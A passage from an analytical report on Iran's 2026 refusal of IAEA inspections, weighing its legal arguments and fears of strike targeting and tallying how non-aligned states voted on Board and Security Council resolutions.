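| August | An approved protocol for inspections in wartime | The agency and Iran |
| September | Guarantees against further attacks | The United States and Israel |
| 18 November | An end to attacks and threats, with assurances that neither will recur | The United States and Israel |
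| 29 November | Condemnation of the attacks | The agency |
| Repeated in November | A final agreement and practical steps towards lifting sanctions | The United States and Iran |

China and Russia supported the demand for guarantees. In a statement of 9 September, which Iran's mission in Vienna published as *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), the three governments called guarantees against further attacks "indispensable" for more cooperation. On 18 November they went further and made the full resumption of inspections conditional on an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and "credible assurances" that neither would recur. The wording comes from Al-Manar's *Joint statement at IAEA Board of Governors sets firm precondition*, which relies on Iranian media. The statement does not rule out partial inspections in the meantime, and China and Russia did not endorse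 Eslami's later demand for a condemnation.

The agency cannot meet most of these conditions, because it does not control American or Israeli forces. Tying inspections to a final agreement could delay them even longer. Savage Minds reports that Iran refused to negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war formally ended, and also wanted reparations, the release of its frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade.

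A wartime protocol is the most reasonable item on the list. Grossi had been offering since July 2025 to discuss arrangements for the bombed sites, including Iran's security concerns. On 3 February 2026 he told Iran that it had not said whether it was willing to start those discussions.

### "Under any circumstances"

In the same letter, Grossi wrote that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats", since Article 3 of the safeguards agreement already requires Iran to cooperate. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) repeats his position that Iran cannot suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". On 13 November he suggested a return to inspections through "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran had told the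 agency that even talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The EU (2026) backed Grossi in September and added that no technical reason kept inspectors out. In a statement published by the UK government, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the same meeting that there was no "technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep them out, but conceded that safety concerns had affected inspections. Britain, France and Germany pointed out in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they took no part in the 2026 strikes. The United States is in a more awkward position because it was telling Iran that the sites were safe to visit while President Trump and other senior officials warned of new attacks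 on them.

Grossi and the Western governments are right that the agreement has no suspension clause. But general rules of international law can temporarily excuse a state from performing a treaty, even if the treaty does not mention them, so "under any circumstances" is too strong. The agency itself stopped work when the bombing started in both years, and Iran was surely not in breach for failing to give inspectors access to Fordow on the day American aircraft bombed it.

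Iran also understates what the agreement provides for abnormal conditions. Article 76, on tighter limits on access in unusual circumstances, does not mention war, but it covers the kind of problem Iran describes and offers a remedy short of closing the sites to inspectors.

### Is access impossible?

Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". In November he said that blaming Iran for the interruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV. He is right about how the interruption began. The joint statement of 9 September referred to new American attacks "in recent days", so inspectors would have faced a real risk that week.

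Damaged sites can remain dangerous after the bombing stops. Foreign Minister Araghchi warned in July 2025 of unexploded munitions and radioactive contamination. Grossi cannot rule these out, since none of his inspectors has been inside the sites. When he says there is no technical obstacle, he can only mean that the agency has the people and equipment to go in.

Iranian workers, however, were evidently getting to the bombed sites, so access was possible. Besides the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, satellite pictures showed activity at Natanz and Fordow in early 2026. Iran may reasonably accept risks for its own staff that it would not accept for foreign inspectors, but that is a judgement about risk.

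Some of what the agency wanted, including overdue reports on Iran's uranium, did not require a visit to a bombed site. On 18 February the agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan enrichment plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. By November, Iran had still not let it see the design.

Iran's best evidence of good faith is the access it has given to the power station at Bushehr. In their November statement, Iran, China and Russia said that Iran had authorised all the inspections scheduled there in 2026. The EU had told the Board in September that inspectors could not conduct any inspections in Iran during the latest reporting period, because Iran had not provided the access the agency requested. Both statements can be true, because the agency inspects Bushehr about once a quarter, and its visits in early June and September fell before and after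 that period. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, inspectors went to Bushehr twice in the three months before the November report. The EU's complaint was presumably about access to other sites.

Inspections resumed at Bushehr within weeks of the last reported attack there, which weakens Iran's claim that attacks make access impossible. Iran's fear that inspections could help its enemies choose targets is easier to reconcile with allowing inspectors into Bushehr, because the plant's location is already known. But the Tehran Research Reactor's location is also known, so this fear does not explain why Iran closed it to inspectors.

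Najafi told reporters in June that Iran had given the agency access to "all unaffected facilities", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities*. His claim was nearly true before the second war, but by June Bushehr was the only site Iran had reopened.

### Force majeure, necessity and countermeasures

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles that is the usual reference for what excuses a state for breaking an international obligation. Three of the excuses it lists resemble Iran's arguments.

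Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. Difficulty and extra cost are not enough. In the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, the tribunal rejected France's force majeure defense because France had shown only that performance was more burdensome. Iran can rely on force majeure to refuse visits during air raids, or to any building that nobody can safely enter, but not to withhold its written reports or to refuse visits to sites where its own staff come and go.

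A state also loses this excuse if it caused the situation. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial of 2 December, argues that the strikes took place because of Iran's uranium stock and its refusal to account for it. Even if this explains why Israel and the United States bombed Iran, the decision was theirs, and breaching safeguards would not make Iran responsible for it.

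**Necessity** fits Iran's fear of targeting better. It allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the international community. Iran came close to this language on 2 February, when it cited its "essential security considerations". Iran can plausibly claim a grave danger because two enemies have bombed it twice, but it has trouble showing that total refusal is the only protection. It could ask for restrictions under Article 76, reject particular inspectors, or let the agency read sensitive designs on Iranian premises. Other states also have an obvious interest in knowing whether Iran's highly enriched uranium is still where it should be.

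Countermeasures let an injured state withhold something it owes to the state that wronged it. If the strikes were illegal, as many governments believe, Iran could take countermeasures against the United States and Israel. But Iran owes inspections to the IAEA, so it would first have to show that the agency had broken an obligation to Iran. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, and each month without inspections makes it harder to reconstruct what happened to the uranium. Najafi's denial that Iran suspended anything also weakens this argument.

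The Vienna Convention articles that Najafi cites are also narrow. Article 61, on impossibility, applies when something indispensable to carrying out a treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. The bombing destroyed buildings, but the uranium may have survived, and Iran must account for it either way. Article 62 requires an unforeseen change in circumstances that were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform the state's remaining obligations. Hungary made both arguments, and also pleaded necessity, to justify abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected all three in 1997.

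Article 62 is harder for Iran to invoke because attacks on its nuclear sites are not new. Its safeguards agreement stayed in force through the 1980–88 war with Iraq, when Iraqi aircraft repeatedly bombed the unfinished reactor at Bushehr. The recent attacks were much larger, and Iran could answer that the earlier raids did not hit enrichment plants holding tonnes of uranium.

Iran has a better argument under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on armed conflict and treaties, which allow a state acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty to the extent that performing it is incompatible with that defence. The articles concern treaty relations between states, and Iran's agreement is with an international organisation, so Iran would have to argue by analogy. Even then, it could withhold information or access only where providing it would hamper its defence, such as information on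 the current location of its uranium. It would have to explain separately why it had closed the Tehran reactor.

### Could inspectors' findings guide an air strike?

Iranian officials tend to treat three claims about targeting as one: that the agency's reports contain useful information, that these reports become public, and that the agency secretly passes inspection data to Iran's enemies. There is evidence for the first two claims, but not for the third.

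The agency sends its quarterly reports on Iran to member governments confidentially, but journalists usually get them within hours. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, printed what it described as the text of the November 2026 report. The Board also releases many reports. On 4 March 2026, four days after the second war began, it released one that named the Isfahan tunnels as a place where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium and described traffic at the entrance.

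An attacker probably learned little from that passage, since the traffic was visible on commercial satellite pictures and the tunnels had already been a target in June 2025. Inspectors inside could reveal much more, such as which containers had survived and where Iran had moved them. The Board asked for this kind of information in its November 2025 resolution, which required Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. The United States sponsored that resolution five months after bombing Iran, so Iran has good reason to be wary of providing the information.

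Iran has for years accused the IAEA of secretly sharing information. In January 2012, an Iranian diplomat suggested to the UN Security Council that the agency might have helped expose a murdered nuclear scientist who had recently met inspectors. The Jerusalem Post reported in September 2026 that Iran was accusing Grossi of passing information to its attackers. The Iranian news agency ABNA infers his complicity mainly from the timing of the attack, which came within a day of the Board's June 2025 resolution, and from his failure to condemn the attack. It also raises the possibility that he is an Israeli spy, but offers no document or witness. Grossi denies sharing confidential information with any government.

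The history of inspections in Iraq shows why the lack of public proof does not settle the matter. After the 1991 war, the Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few experts of its own, so it borrowed staff and equipment from governments and relied on their intelligence. According to former inspector Scott Ritter, it also listened to Iraqi communications, with help from the United States and Israel, to find out how officials were hiding weapons.

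For years, Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders had reportedly not been told.

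The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors left. William Arkin, a military analyst, argued in the same newspaper that they chose targets using what the inspections had revealed about Saddam Hussein's security services. His argument rests on the target list and is less well established than the eavesdropping. Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years.

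These reports concerned UNSCOM. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq, so the reports do not prove that the agency leaks now. They do show that a government can use an inspection team for spying without the knowledge of the team's own leaders, so Grossi's sincerity would not rule out spying through the IAEA. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it required the new commission to employ its staff as UN civil servants instead of borrowing them from governments.

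Better data protection would address much of Iran's concern in the present dispute. Inspectors could verify the uranium and tell the Board how much they had found, while keeping exact locations out of the agency's reports. Iran has not publicly proposed this arrangement. It has asked in general terms for firm guarantees and has meanwhile reported nothing about the material.

The Jewish Press makes the opposite mistake when it calls transparency the "surest protection against attack". Natanz and Fordow were under inspection when Israel and the United States bombed them. Secrecy has not protected Iran either, since the missing uranium is one of the main reasons its enemies give for threatening to strike again.

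### Must the agency condemn the attacks first?

On 29 November, Eslami said the agency cannot demand to inspect attacked sites "as long as the agency is unwilling to condemn military attacks," as quoted by Republic World. This condition has little to do with danger, because a condemnation would not clear unexploded bombs or keep the agency's data from American officials. The Jewish Press correctly points out that the safeguards agreement does not make access depend on a condemnation. Articles published in the first days of December still presented the condition as Iran's current position.

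Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, complained of unequal treatment, contrasting Grossi's "I condemn" over Zaporizhzhia with his more general language on Iran. Grossi has spoken sharply about the Ukrainian plant. After drones hit it in April 2024, he called the attacks "reckless" and said they "must cease immediately". He began his statement to a special Board session on 2 March 2026 by saying that everyone had been following the attacks on Iran "with concern" (IAEA, 2026).

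On the law, though, Grossi was blunter about the attacks on Iran than Baghaei suggests. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attacks began, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, whatever the context. He also recalled resolutions by the agency's members under which any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter. He named Israel and the United States as the attackers in his written reports, but did not use the word "condemn". He has condemned attacks at Zaporizhzhia, where Russia and Ukraine blame each other, but has generally avoided saying who was responsible.

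The risks also differed. Zaporizhzhia has six large reactors and their spent fuel, so an attack could spread radioactive material over a wide area. Damage at an enrichment plant mostly threatens people nearby, often through toxic chemicals. Bushehr is a fairer comparison, and Grossi warned the Security Council in June 2025 that a direct hit there could release a great deal of radioactivity. In June 2026 he told the Board that Ukraine was "not the only place" where war was undermining nuclear safety, and discussed Iran and a drone strike near a power station in the United Arab Emirates (IAEA, 2026). These differences justify some of the contrast in his tone, but they do not explain why he could not simply condemn the strikes on Iran.

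Iran has a stronger complaint against the Board. The Board condemned Israel within a week of its June 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor. The Security Council also condemned Israel, and the agency's members suspended technical assistance to Israel that September. In March 2022 the Board deplored Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear facilities, and it later called on Russia to leave Zaporizhzhia. But according to the joint statement by Iran, China and Russia, the draft resolution that Western governments put to the Board in September 2026 did not explicitly mention the attacks on Iran. Board members who want Iran to see the agency as impartial could reasonably condemn those attacks and demand the overdue reports in the same resolution.

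## How did non-aligned states vote on Iran?

Since 2022, non-aligned states on the IAEA's Board have rarely sided with Iran in votes, but many have refused to vote against it. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is a group of about 120 states, including Iran, that belong to no great-power bloc. The Board passed eight resolutions on Iran's safeguards between June 2022 and September 2026, and at most one NAM member voted against each. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, nine of the thirteen NAM members that took part in the vote abstained.

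### Eight resolutions

The Board votes behind closed doors, and most published counts come from diplomats who speak to reporters anonymously. These counts appear reliable. For June 2026, the diplomats quoted in WTOP News' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) gave the same figures that Cakirtekin (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*, attributes to an IAEA statement. It is harder to find out how individual states voted, because diplomats usually name the few that voted against and often leave out those that abstained.

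The table gives each count, with the share in favour worked out from all members that voted, including those that abstained.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | NAM members named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2022 | Called on Iran to explain uranium at undeclared sites | 30 | 2 | 3 | 86% | Abstained: India, Libya, Pakistan |
| 17 November 2022 | Decided that Iran's cooperation was "essential and urgent" | 26 | 2 | 5 | 79% | Abstained: India, Namibia, Pakistan, Qatar, South Africa |
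| 5 June 2024 | Repeated those demands and asked Iran to readmit barred inspectors | 20 | 2 | 12 | 59% | None |
| 21 November 2024 | Censured Iran for failing to cooperate fully | 19 | 3 | 12 | 56% | Against: Burkina Faso. Did not vote: Venezuela |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 58% | For: Colombia, Ecuador, Morocco. Against: Burkina Faso. Abstained: Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Thailand. Did not vote: Venezuela |
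| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full compliance and information on Iran's uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | 56% | Against: Niger |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded complete information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | 62% | Against: Niger. Did not vote: Venezuela |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 68% | Against: Niger |

The Iran Primer's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Rebukes Iran* gives both 2022 vote counts, and Iran International's *IAEA Resolution Critical Of Iran Passes Overwhelmingly* (2022) confirms the first. USIP covers the June 2024 vote, The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* covers November 2024, and Arms Control Today covers November 2025. The country names for June 2025 come from *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025), by the Armenian news site PanARMENIAN.Net. Its totals match those in Jones's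 *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (2025). For September 2026, The Straits Times names the three opponents but not the eight abstaining states.

Russia and China voted against all eight resolutions. Neither is a NAM member, though both attend its meetings as observers. Burkina Faso and Niger were the only NAM members to vote against any of the eight. Both have military governments close to Russia, which may explain their votes better than Iran's arguments do.

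Support for resolutions against Iran was lowest between late 2024 and late 2025, when only 19 members voted for each one. The largest fall came earlier, between November 2022 and June 2024, when votes in favour dropped from 26 to 20 and abstentions rose from 5 to 12. The June 2024 resolution largely repeated the demands of November 2022, and Iran's nuclear sites had not yet been bombed, so neither a harsher text nor the bombing explains the fall.

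### Who was on the Board?

Some of these changes reflect new members rather than changes of mind. Every September, the IAEA's General Conference elects members to replace those whose two-year terms have ended. In 2022 it filled 11 of the 35 seats, as the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2022) shows. The new members would serve until the end of the 2024 conference. The 13 designated members serve one-year terms, but many return every year.

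Abstentions in the Board's votes on Iran rose from three in June 2022 to five in November. Two of the five, Namibia and Qatar, had joined the Board only in September, so we can't tell from their abstentions whether opinion had changed. South Africa was on the Board for both votes, and its position did change. All 35 members voted in June and only India, Libya and Pakistan abstained, so South Africa must have voted in favour. It abstained in November and again in June 2025. India and Pakistan abstained all three times.

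The best comparisons are between votes held in the same Board year, such as those of November 2024 and June 2025. The November resolution censured Iran, while the June resolution took the much graver step of finding it in non-compliance. Nineteen members supported each resolution, and the same three voted against both. In June, one fewer member abstained and one more did not vote.

The Board's make-up also limits what its votes can show about the non-aligned world. Well over half of the world's states belong to NAM, but its members held only 14 of the 35 seats in June 2025. Overall, 58 per cent of the members that voted supported the resolution, but only three of the 13 NAM members that voted did so (23 per cent), compared with 16 of the 20 others (80 per cent).

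Joint statements give a rough idea of opinion outside the Board. In September 2022, 56 states joined a statement supporting the Board's June resolution, according to Western governments quoted by The Iran Primer. Before the vote in June 2024, Russia, China, Belarus, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe joined Iran in a statement against the draft resolution. All seven except Russia and China are NAM members. The numbers of signatories are not directly comparable, because the statements were made almost two years apart and concerned different resolutions. Most of the agency's members signed neither statement.

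At the 2022 conference, Iran refused to support Saudi Arabia's candidacy for the Board, arguing that a few countries monopolised the seats of its regional group, the Middle East and South Asia. Saudi Arabia said that no other member of the group objected. Iran demanded a vote, and Saudi Arabia won 107 votes in a secret ballot, with 17 states abstaining. Because the ballot was secret, fear of offending Saudi Arabia or the United States cannot easily explain the result. But a state could support Saudi Arabia for the seat and still agree with Iran about inspections.

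Unpaid dues can also affect the count, because IAEA members that fall too far behind lose their vote. Venezuela had no vote in June 2025. It had signed Iran's statement a year earlier, so it would probably have opposed the resolution. Iran International reports that Venezuela was also barred from voting in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one member could not vote that September because of arrears, but does not name it.

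### What can an abstention show?

An abstention shows only that a government did not want to endorse or oppose a particular text at the time of the vote, not whether it thinks Iran broke its agreement, agrees with Iran about Israel, dislikes the timing, or wants to avoid a quarrel.

Observers have interpreted abstentions on Iran very differently. After India abstained in June 2022, The Hindu's *IAEA abstention on Iran in line with India’s Russia, non-alignment policy* said the vote was seen as a significant show of support for Tehran and connected it with India's refusal to take sides over Russia's war in Ukraine. In September 2026 the Iranian site Tabnak interpreted the eight abstentions more modestly, as a sign of caution or a lack of open support for the Western proposal. Tabnak's interpretation is safer because it doesn't infer support for Iran from an abstention.

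A 2022 vote by Singapore shows that an abstention can be misleading. On 16 November, Singapore, a NAM member, abstained on a UN resolution about human rights in Iran. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Explanation of Vote on the Country-Specific Resolution on Iran, 16 November 2022* (2022) says that Singapore abstains on all such resolutions about single countries because it considers them selective and politically driven, and asks others not to take its vote as a position on the substance. The next day, the IAEA's Board voted on a resolution about Iran's undeclared uranium. Singapore, which had just joined the Board, was not among the five members that abstained, so it either supported the resolution or was one of two members absent. Its objection to singling out countries over human rights evidently did not lead it to abstain on safeguards.

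The abstaining members were also too few to block a resolution. The November 2025 resolution would have passed by 19 votes to 15 even if all twelve had voted against it. They could have shown Iran much stronger support by voting against it, without risking its defeat, but they chose not to, possibly because this would have annoyed the United States and the Europeans more than abstaining did.

A change in a government's vote is more informative than a single abstention. South Africa moved from support in June 2022 to abstention that November, which shows that it had become less willing to back the Western governments on this question but doesn't explain why. Pakistan's repeated abstentions are harder to interpret on their own, but its Security Council vote in September 2025 made its position clearer.

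### The Security Council votes of September 2025

In the Security Council, an abstention worked against Iran. Under the resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return thirty days after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made that complaint on 28 August 2025. To keep the sanctions lifted, Iran then needed nine of the Council's fifteen members to vote in favour and no permanent member to veto.

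On 19 September only four members voted in favour, while nine voted against and two abstained. Six of the fifteen members belonged to NAM, and they split three ways:

- Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted.
- Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against.
- Guyana abstained.

On 26 September, Russia and China proposed delaying the sanctions by six months to leave time for diplomacy. The Council split the same way, and the sanctions returned two days later.

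The non-aligned votes did not decide the outcome, because Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed either draft. The sanctions would have returned even if Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia had abstained, so their decision to vote against and openly side with the West is stronger evidence of their views. But their governments may have had their own reasons for pleasing Washington, and they voted after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran.

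Algeria and Pakistan had abstained at the IAEA three months earlier. Their votes in New York suggest that some governments that abstained on the Board were willing to help Iran avoid sanctions. These governments could have considered sanctions counterproductive and still wanted the inspectors back, so their votes don't show that they thought Iran could refuse inspectors.

### Did the attacks win Iran votes?

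Support for the Board's resolutions on Iran did not fall after the attacks on inspected sites in June 2025, which suggests that the attacks did not persuade many governments that Iran was right to refuse access. The non-compliance finding, made just before the bombing, had 19 votes in favour and three against, as did the demand for full compliance five months later. Niger replaced Burkina Faso as the only NAM member opposed. New members had joined the Board between the two votes, so some governments could have changed their minds without changing the totals.

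The second war is a better test because the Board's membership stayed the same for all three votes from November 2025 to September 2026, which fell between two annual elections. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Veto Gate was still covering resolutions at that year's General Conference on 18 September, so the new members had not yet taken their seats when the Board voted.

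Support rose from 19 to 21 and then to 23, while abstentions fell from twelve to ten and then to eight. The same three members voted against each time. One member did not take part in each vote, so at least three members that had abstained in November must have voted in favour by September. If the same member missed all three votes, at least four did. The reports do not name the members that switched. Nine of the eleven members that abstained in June 2025 belonged to NAM, so some of those that later switched probably did too.

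The United States and Iran exchanged strikes only hours before the vote in June 2026. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the agency, told Iran International that the guilty party was now putting pressure on its victim, and that Grossi could not send inspectors to sites that might be attacked at any moment. This is Iran's argument from danger, and it was unusually persuasive that morning. The resolution still won two more votes than the one in November. Three months later, the Board took the more serious step of reporting Iran to the Security Council, with two more votes in favour than in June.

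These votes do not prove that Iran lost support because of the war. By September, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for almost fifteen months, which may have worried governments that were otherwise sympathetic. Iran had also attacked the Arab Gulf states and Jordan, and the Security Council condemned those attacks on 11 March 2026 by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. Seven of the Council's members at the time belonged to NAM, so at least five of them voted to condemn Iran. Some governments that abstained in Vienna in November may have changed their votes because of the attacks.

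The bombing may still have prevented a larger swing against Iran. In September 2026, with Iran's most heavily enriched uranium unaccounted for, the Board's resolution received 68 per cent support. In June 2022, when the main dispute was over traces of uranium from decades-old work, 86 per cent of members had supported a much milder resolution. Changes in the Board's membership explain some of the difference, and the attacks may explain some too. But support for the Western resolutions grew during the second war despite any sympathy the attacks created.

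## Why did sympathy with the complaint not become votes for Iran?

Many non-aligned governments agree with Iran that Israel should accept inspections, but few conclude that Iran may refuse them in the meantime. Seven of the states that voted in 2009 to call on Israel to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards signed a statement in 2023 telling Iran to meet its own obligations immediately. Some governments also had their own reasons not to side with Iran. India wanted a nuclear deal with the United States, and several Arab governments feared Iran.

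### What NAM's statements support

NAM's joint statements in Vienna contain much of Iran's complaint, but they also support the inspectors. In September 2003, early in the investigation of Iran's undeclared work, the Non-Aligned Movement (2003) praised the agency's "extensive verification activities" and expressed "full support" for its efforts to resolve the outstanding questions.

Iran had its best chance to change this language in August 2012, when it took over the leadership of NAM for three years (Ortendahl and Stricker, *Iran's heading of the Non-Aligned Movement*) and hosted a summit attended by 29 heads of state (IDSA, *The Iranian Nuclear Imbroglio and the NAM Summit*). In *NAM Countries Hypocritical on Iran*, Albright and Stricker, two American critics of Iran's programme, called the summit's final document "troubling and even hypocritical" for supporting the programme.

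Two weeks later Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, read out a NAM statement in Vienna, which the Kuwaiti news agency KUNA reported at length. The statement supported Iran on two points. It said that other states must respect Iran's choices about nuclear fuel, and it distinguished a state's legal obligations from the measures it takes voluntarily, which is the core of Iran's argument from sovereignty. But Soltanieh also had to read that NAM had confidence in the "professionalism and impartiality" of the IAEA's staff, whom Iran now accuses of bias. NAM did warn against "undue pressure or interference" in the IAEA's work, so it evidently trusted the inspectors more than the governments that might pressure them.

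In the same statement, NAM criticised Israel for insisting that safeguards could not be separated from the regional peace process, and replied that there was "no automatic sequence" requiring a peace settlement first. NAM repeated this almost word for word in its 2021 *Application of IAEA safeguards in the Middle East*. This is awkward for Iran, which in 2026 wanted normal inspections to wait for a permanent end to the war. Iran could answer that it was being bombed, whereas Israel was only waiting for better relations. But a government that took NAM's reasoning seriously would be suspicious of any state that made inspections depend on peace.

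To end the inequality, NAM also asks the agency in the 2021 statement to give priority to bringing every state in the region under comprehensive safeguards. It welcomes the agreements that its own members have concluded "in fulfillment of their obligation" under the NPT, and it does not make that obligation depend on Israel's. Of the three conclusions that Iranian officials draw from their grievance, NAM therefore supports the mildest, that Israel should be inspected too.

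Joint statements probably overstate how much NAM's members agree. In *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2012) drew on their experience in the delegations of NAM observer states and found that a small subset of members tended to dominate the movement's nuclear politics. A government with little interest in the subject can let a text pass in Vienna without being willing to vote for it. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, recommended the book as a guide to a movement struggling to reconcile its traditional positions with "ever more diverse national interests".

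### The votes on Israel

Votes at the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a seat, are a better test of sympathy. For nearly twenty years Arab states sponsored resolutions there on Israel's nuclear capabilities, and one passed for the first time in 2009, according to Nurja and Crail's *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short*. It called on Israel to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards. A similar resolution failed the next year. The Arab states left the matter off the agenda in 2011 and 2012, according to Davenport's *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA*, and then lost three more times. Davenport's *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution*, The Times of Israel's *IAEA rejects Arab-backed resolution pressuring Israel to join NPT* and Arms Control Today's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails* (2015) give the later counts.

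| Year | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | Rejected |

The IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009) records each state's vote on the resolution that passed. Among NAM members, 43 voted in favour, eleven abstained and none voted against. In June 2025, by contrast, most NAM members on the Board abstained in the vote on Iran.

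Several speakers that day made Iran's argument. Lebanon, speaking for the Arab states, complained of double standards and of charges against other countries "without solid proof". Cuba accused the United States of harassing some states in the region over alleged non-compliance while giving Israel nuclear assistance. Soltanieh, speaking for Iran, offered to pay for a fact-finding mission to establish whether Israel had nuclear weapons. But none of the speakers, including Soltanieh, claimed that Israel's position allowed another state to keep inspectors out. They wanted Israel to accept the duties its neighbours already had.

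Israel's delegate called the resolution itself "the height of hypocrisy and double standards", arguing that it named only Israel, which had broken no treaty, while several of the resolution's sponsors had broken theirs. *The IAEA and Israel*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, adds that the conference told Israel to join the NPT but did not make the same demand of India and Pakistan. Pakistan, which has never joined the treaty, voted for the resolution.

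The European Union and the United States objected mainly to naming Israel. Both had supported an Egyptian resolution, adopted by the conference a day earlier, that called on all states in the region to join the NPT. According to a leaked US State Department cable, *IAEA/GC/Middle East Outcomes* (2009), Israel had also agreed to that text in a deal brokered by the Americans and Europeans. The aim of inspecting Israel therefore has even wider support than the vote of 49 to 45 suggests, though a text that names no country puts little pressure on Israel.

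Support for the resolution naming Israel fell from 45 per cent of voting states in 2009 to 31 per cent in 2015, counting abstentions. Israel worked to bring this about and, according to JTA's *UN nuclear watchdog rejects Egyptian proposal to monitor Israeli sites*, sent diplomats to several countries before the 2015 vote. By then fewer than 45 states were voting for the resolution, although NAM alone had far more members than that in the conference. Many governments that endorse NAM's criticism of Israel were evidently unwilling to vote for the resolution, so it is hardly surprising that they did not vote for Iran.

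### Counting Iran's supporters

Governments can take Iran's side by signing a joint statement, but few have done so. On 11 June 2025, the day before the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Venezuela asked the agency to publish a statement on behalf of seven states. The IAEA's *Joint Statement by several Member States on Agenda Item 6(f)* (2025) lists them as Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. Apart from Iran, only four were NAM members.

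A September 2023 statement criticising Iran had nine times as many signatories. The *Joint Statement on NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Denmark's Foreign Ministry, 2023) lists 63 states that called on Iran to "act immediately to fulfil its legal obligations" and thanked the IAEA for its impartial work. The signatories included the whole European Union, but also thirteen NAM members. Seven of these had voted for the 2009 resolution on Israel: Ecuador, Kuwait, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The two texts are fourteen years apart, and governments had changed in Ecuador and Yemen. Still, the overlap shows that a state can complain about Israel and press Iran without contradicting itself.

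The great majority of NAM members signed neither statement. Signing is also easier for members of a bloc that decides together, such as the EU, so the gap in signatures is larger than the gap in worldwide opinion.

Iran has attracted somewhat more support by asking other states to oppose attacks on nuclear sites. Fifteen countries opposed them on 18 September 2026, according to Press TV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026). The list published by Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) includes Brazil, which had not joined the statement of June 2025. In October Iran read out a similar text at the UN General Assembly on behalf of twelve countries (Tehran Times, *Twelve countries condemn any attack or threat against nuclear facilities*). Eight of the twelve were NAM members other than Iran, including Pakistan and Niger. Brazil did not sign this text. Egypt,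 Indonesia and South Africa, which had all abstained when the Board found Iran in non-compliance, did not sign either.

The October text calls on all states to preserve the "integrity and credibility" of the safeguards system. It does not name Israel or the United States as attackers or defend keeping inspectors out, so a government could sign it while believing that Iran should reopen its sites immediately.

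Iran had trouble winning NAM's support on attacks against nuclear sites long before the war. At the 2009 General Conference, it tried to make an earlier resolution against such attacks legally binding. NAM's members could not agree on the proposal, so it never came to a vote, according to Al Jazeera's *Israel pressured on nuclear sites*. The State Department's cable lists the "defusing" of Iran's agenda item among the conference's good results. The conference still adopted a decision on such attacks that year, which Iran and its partners continue to cite. NAM called for a negotiated treaty on the subject in 2012, so its members did not object to the principle. Iran reportedly withdrew another draft against attacks at the General Conference of September 2025, three months after the bombing.

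### The review conference of 2026

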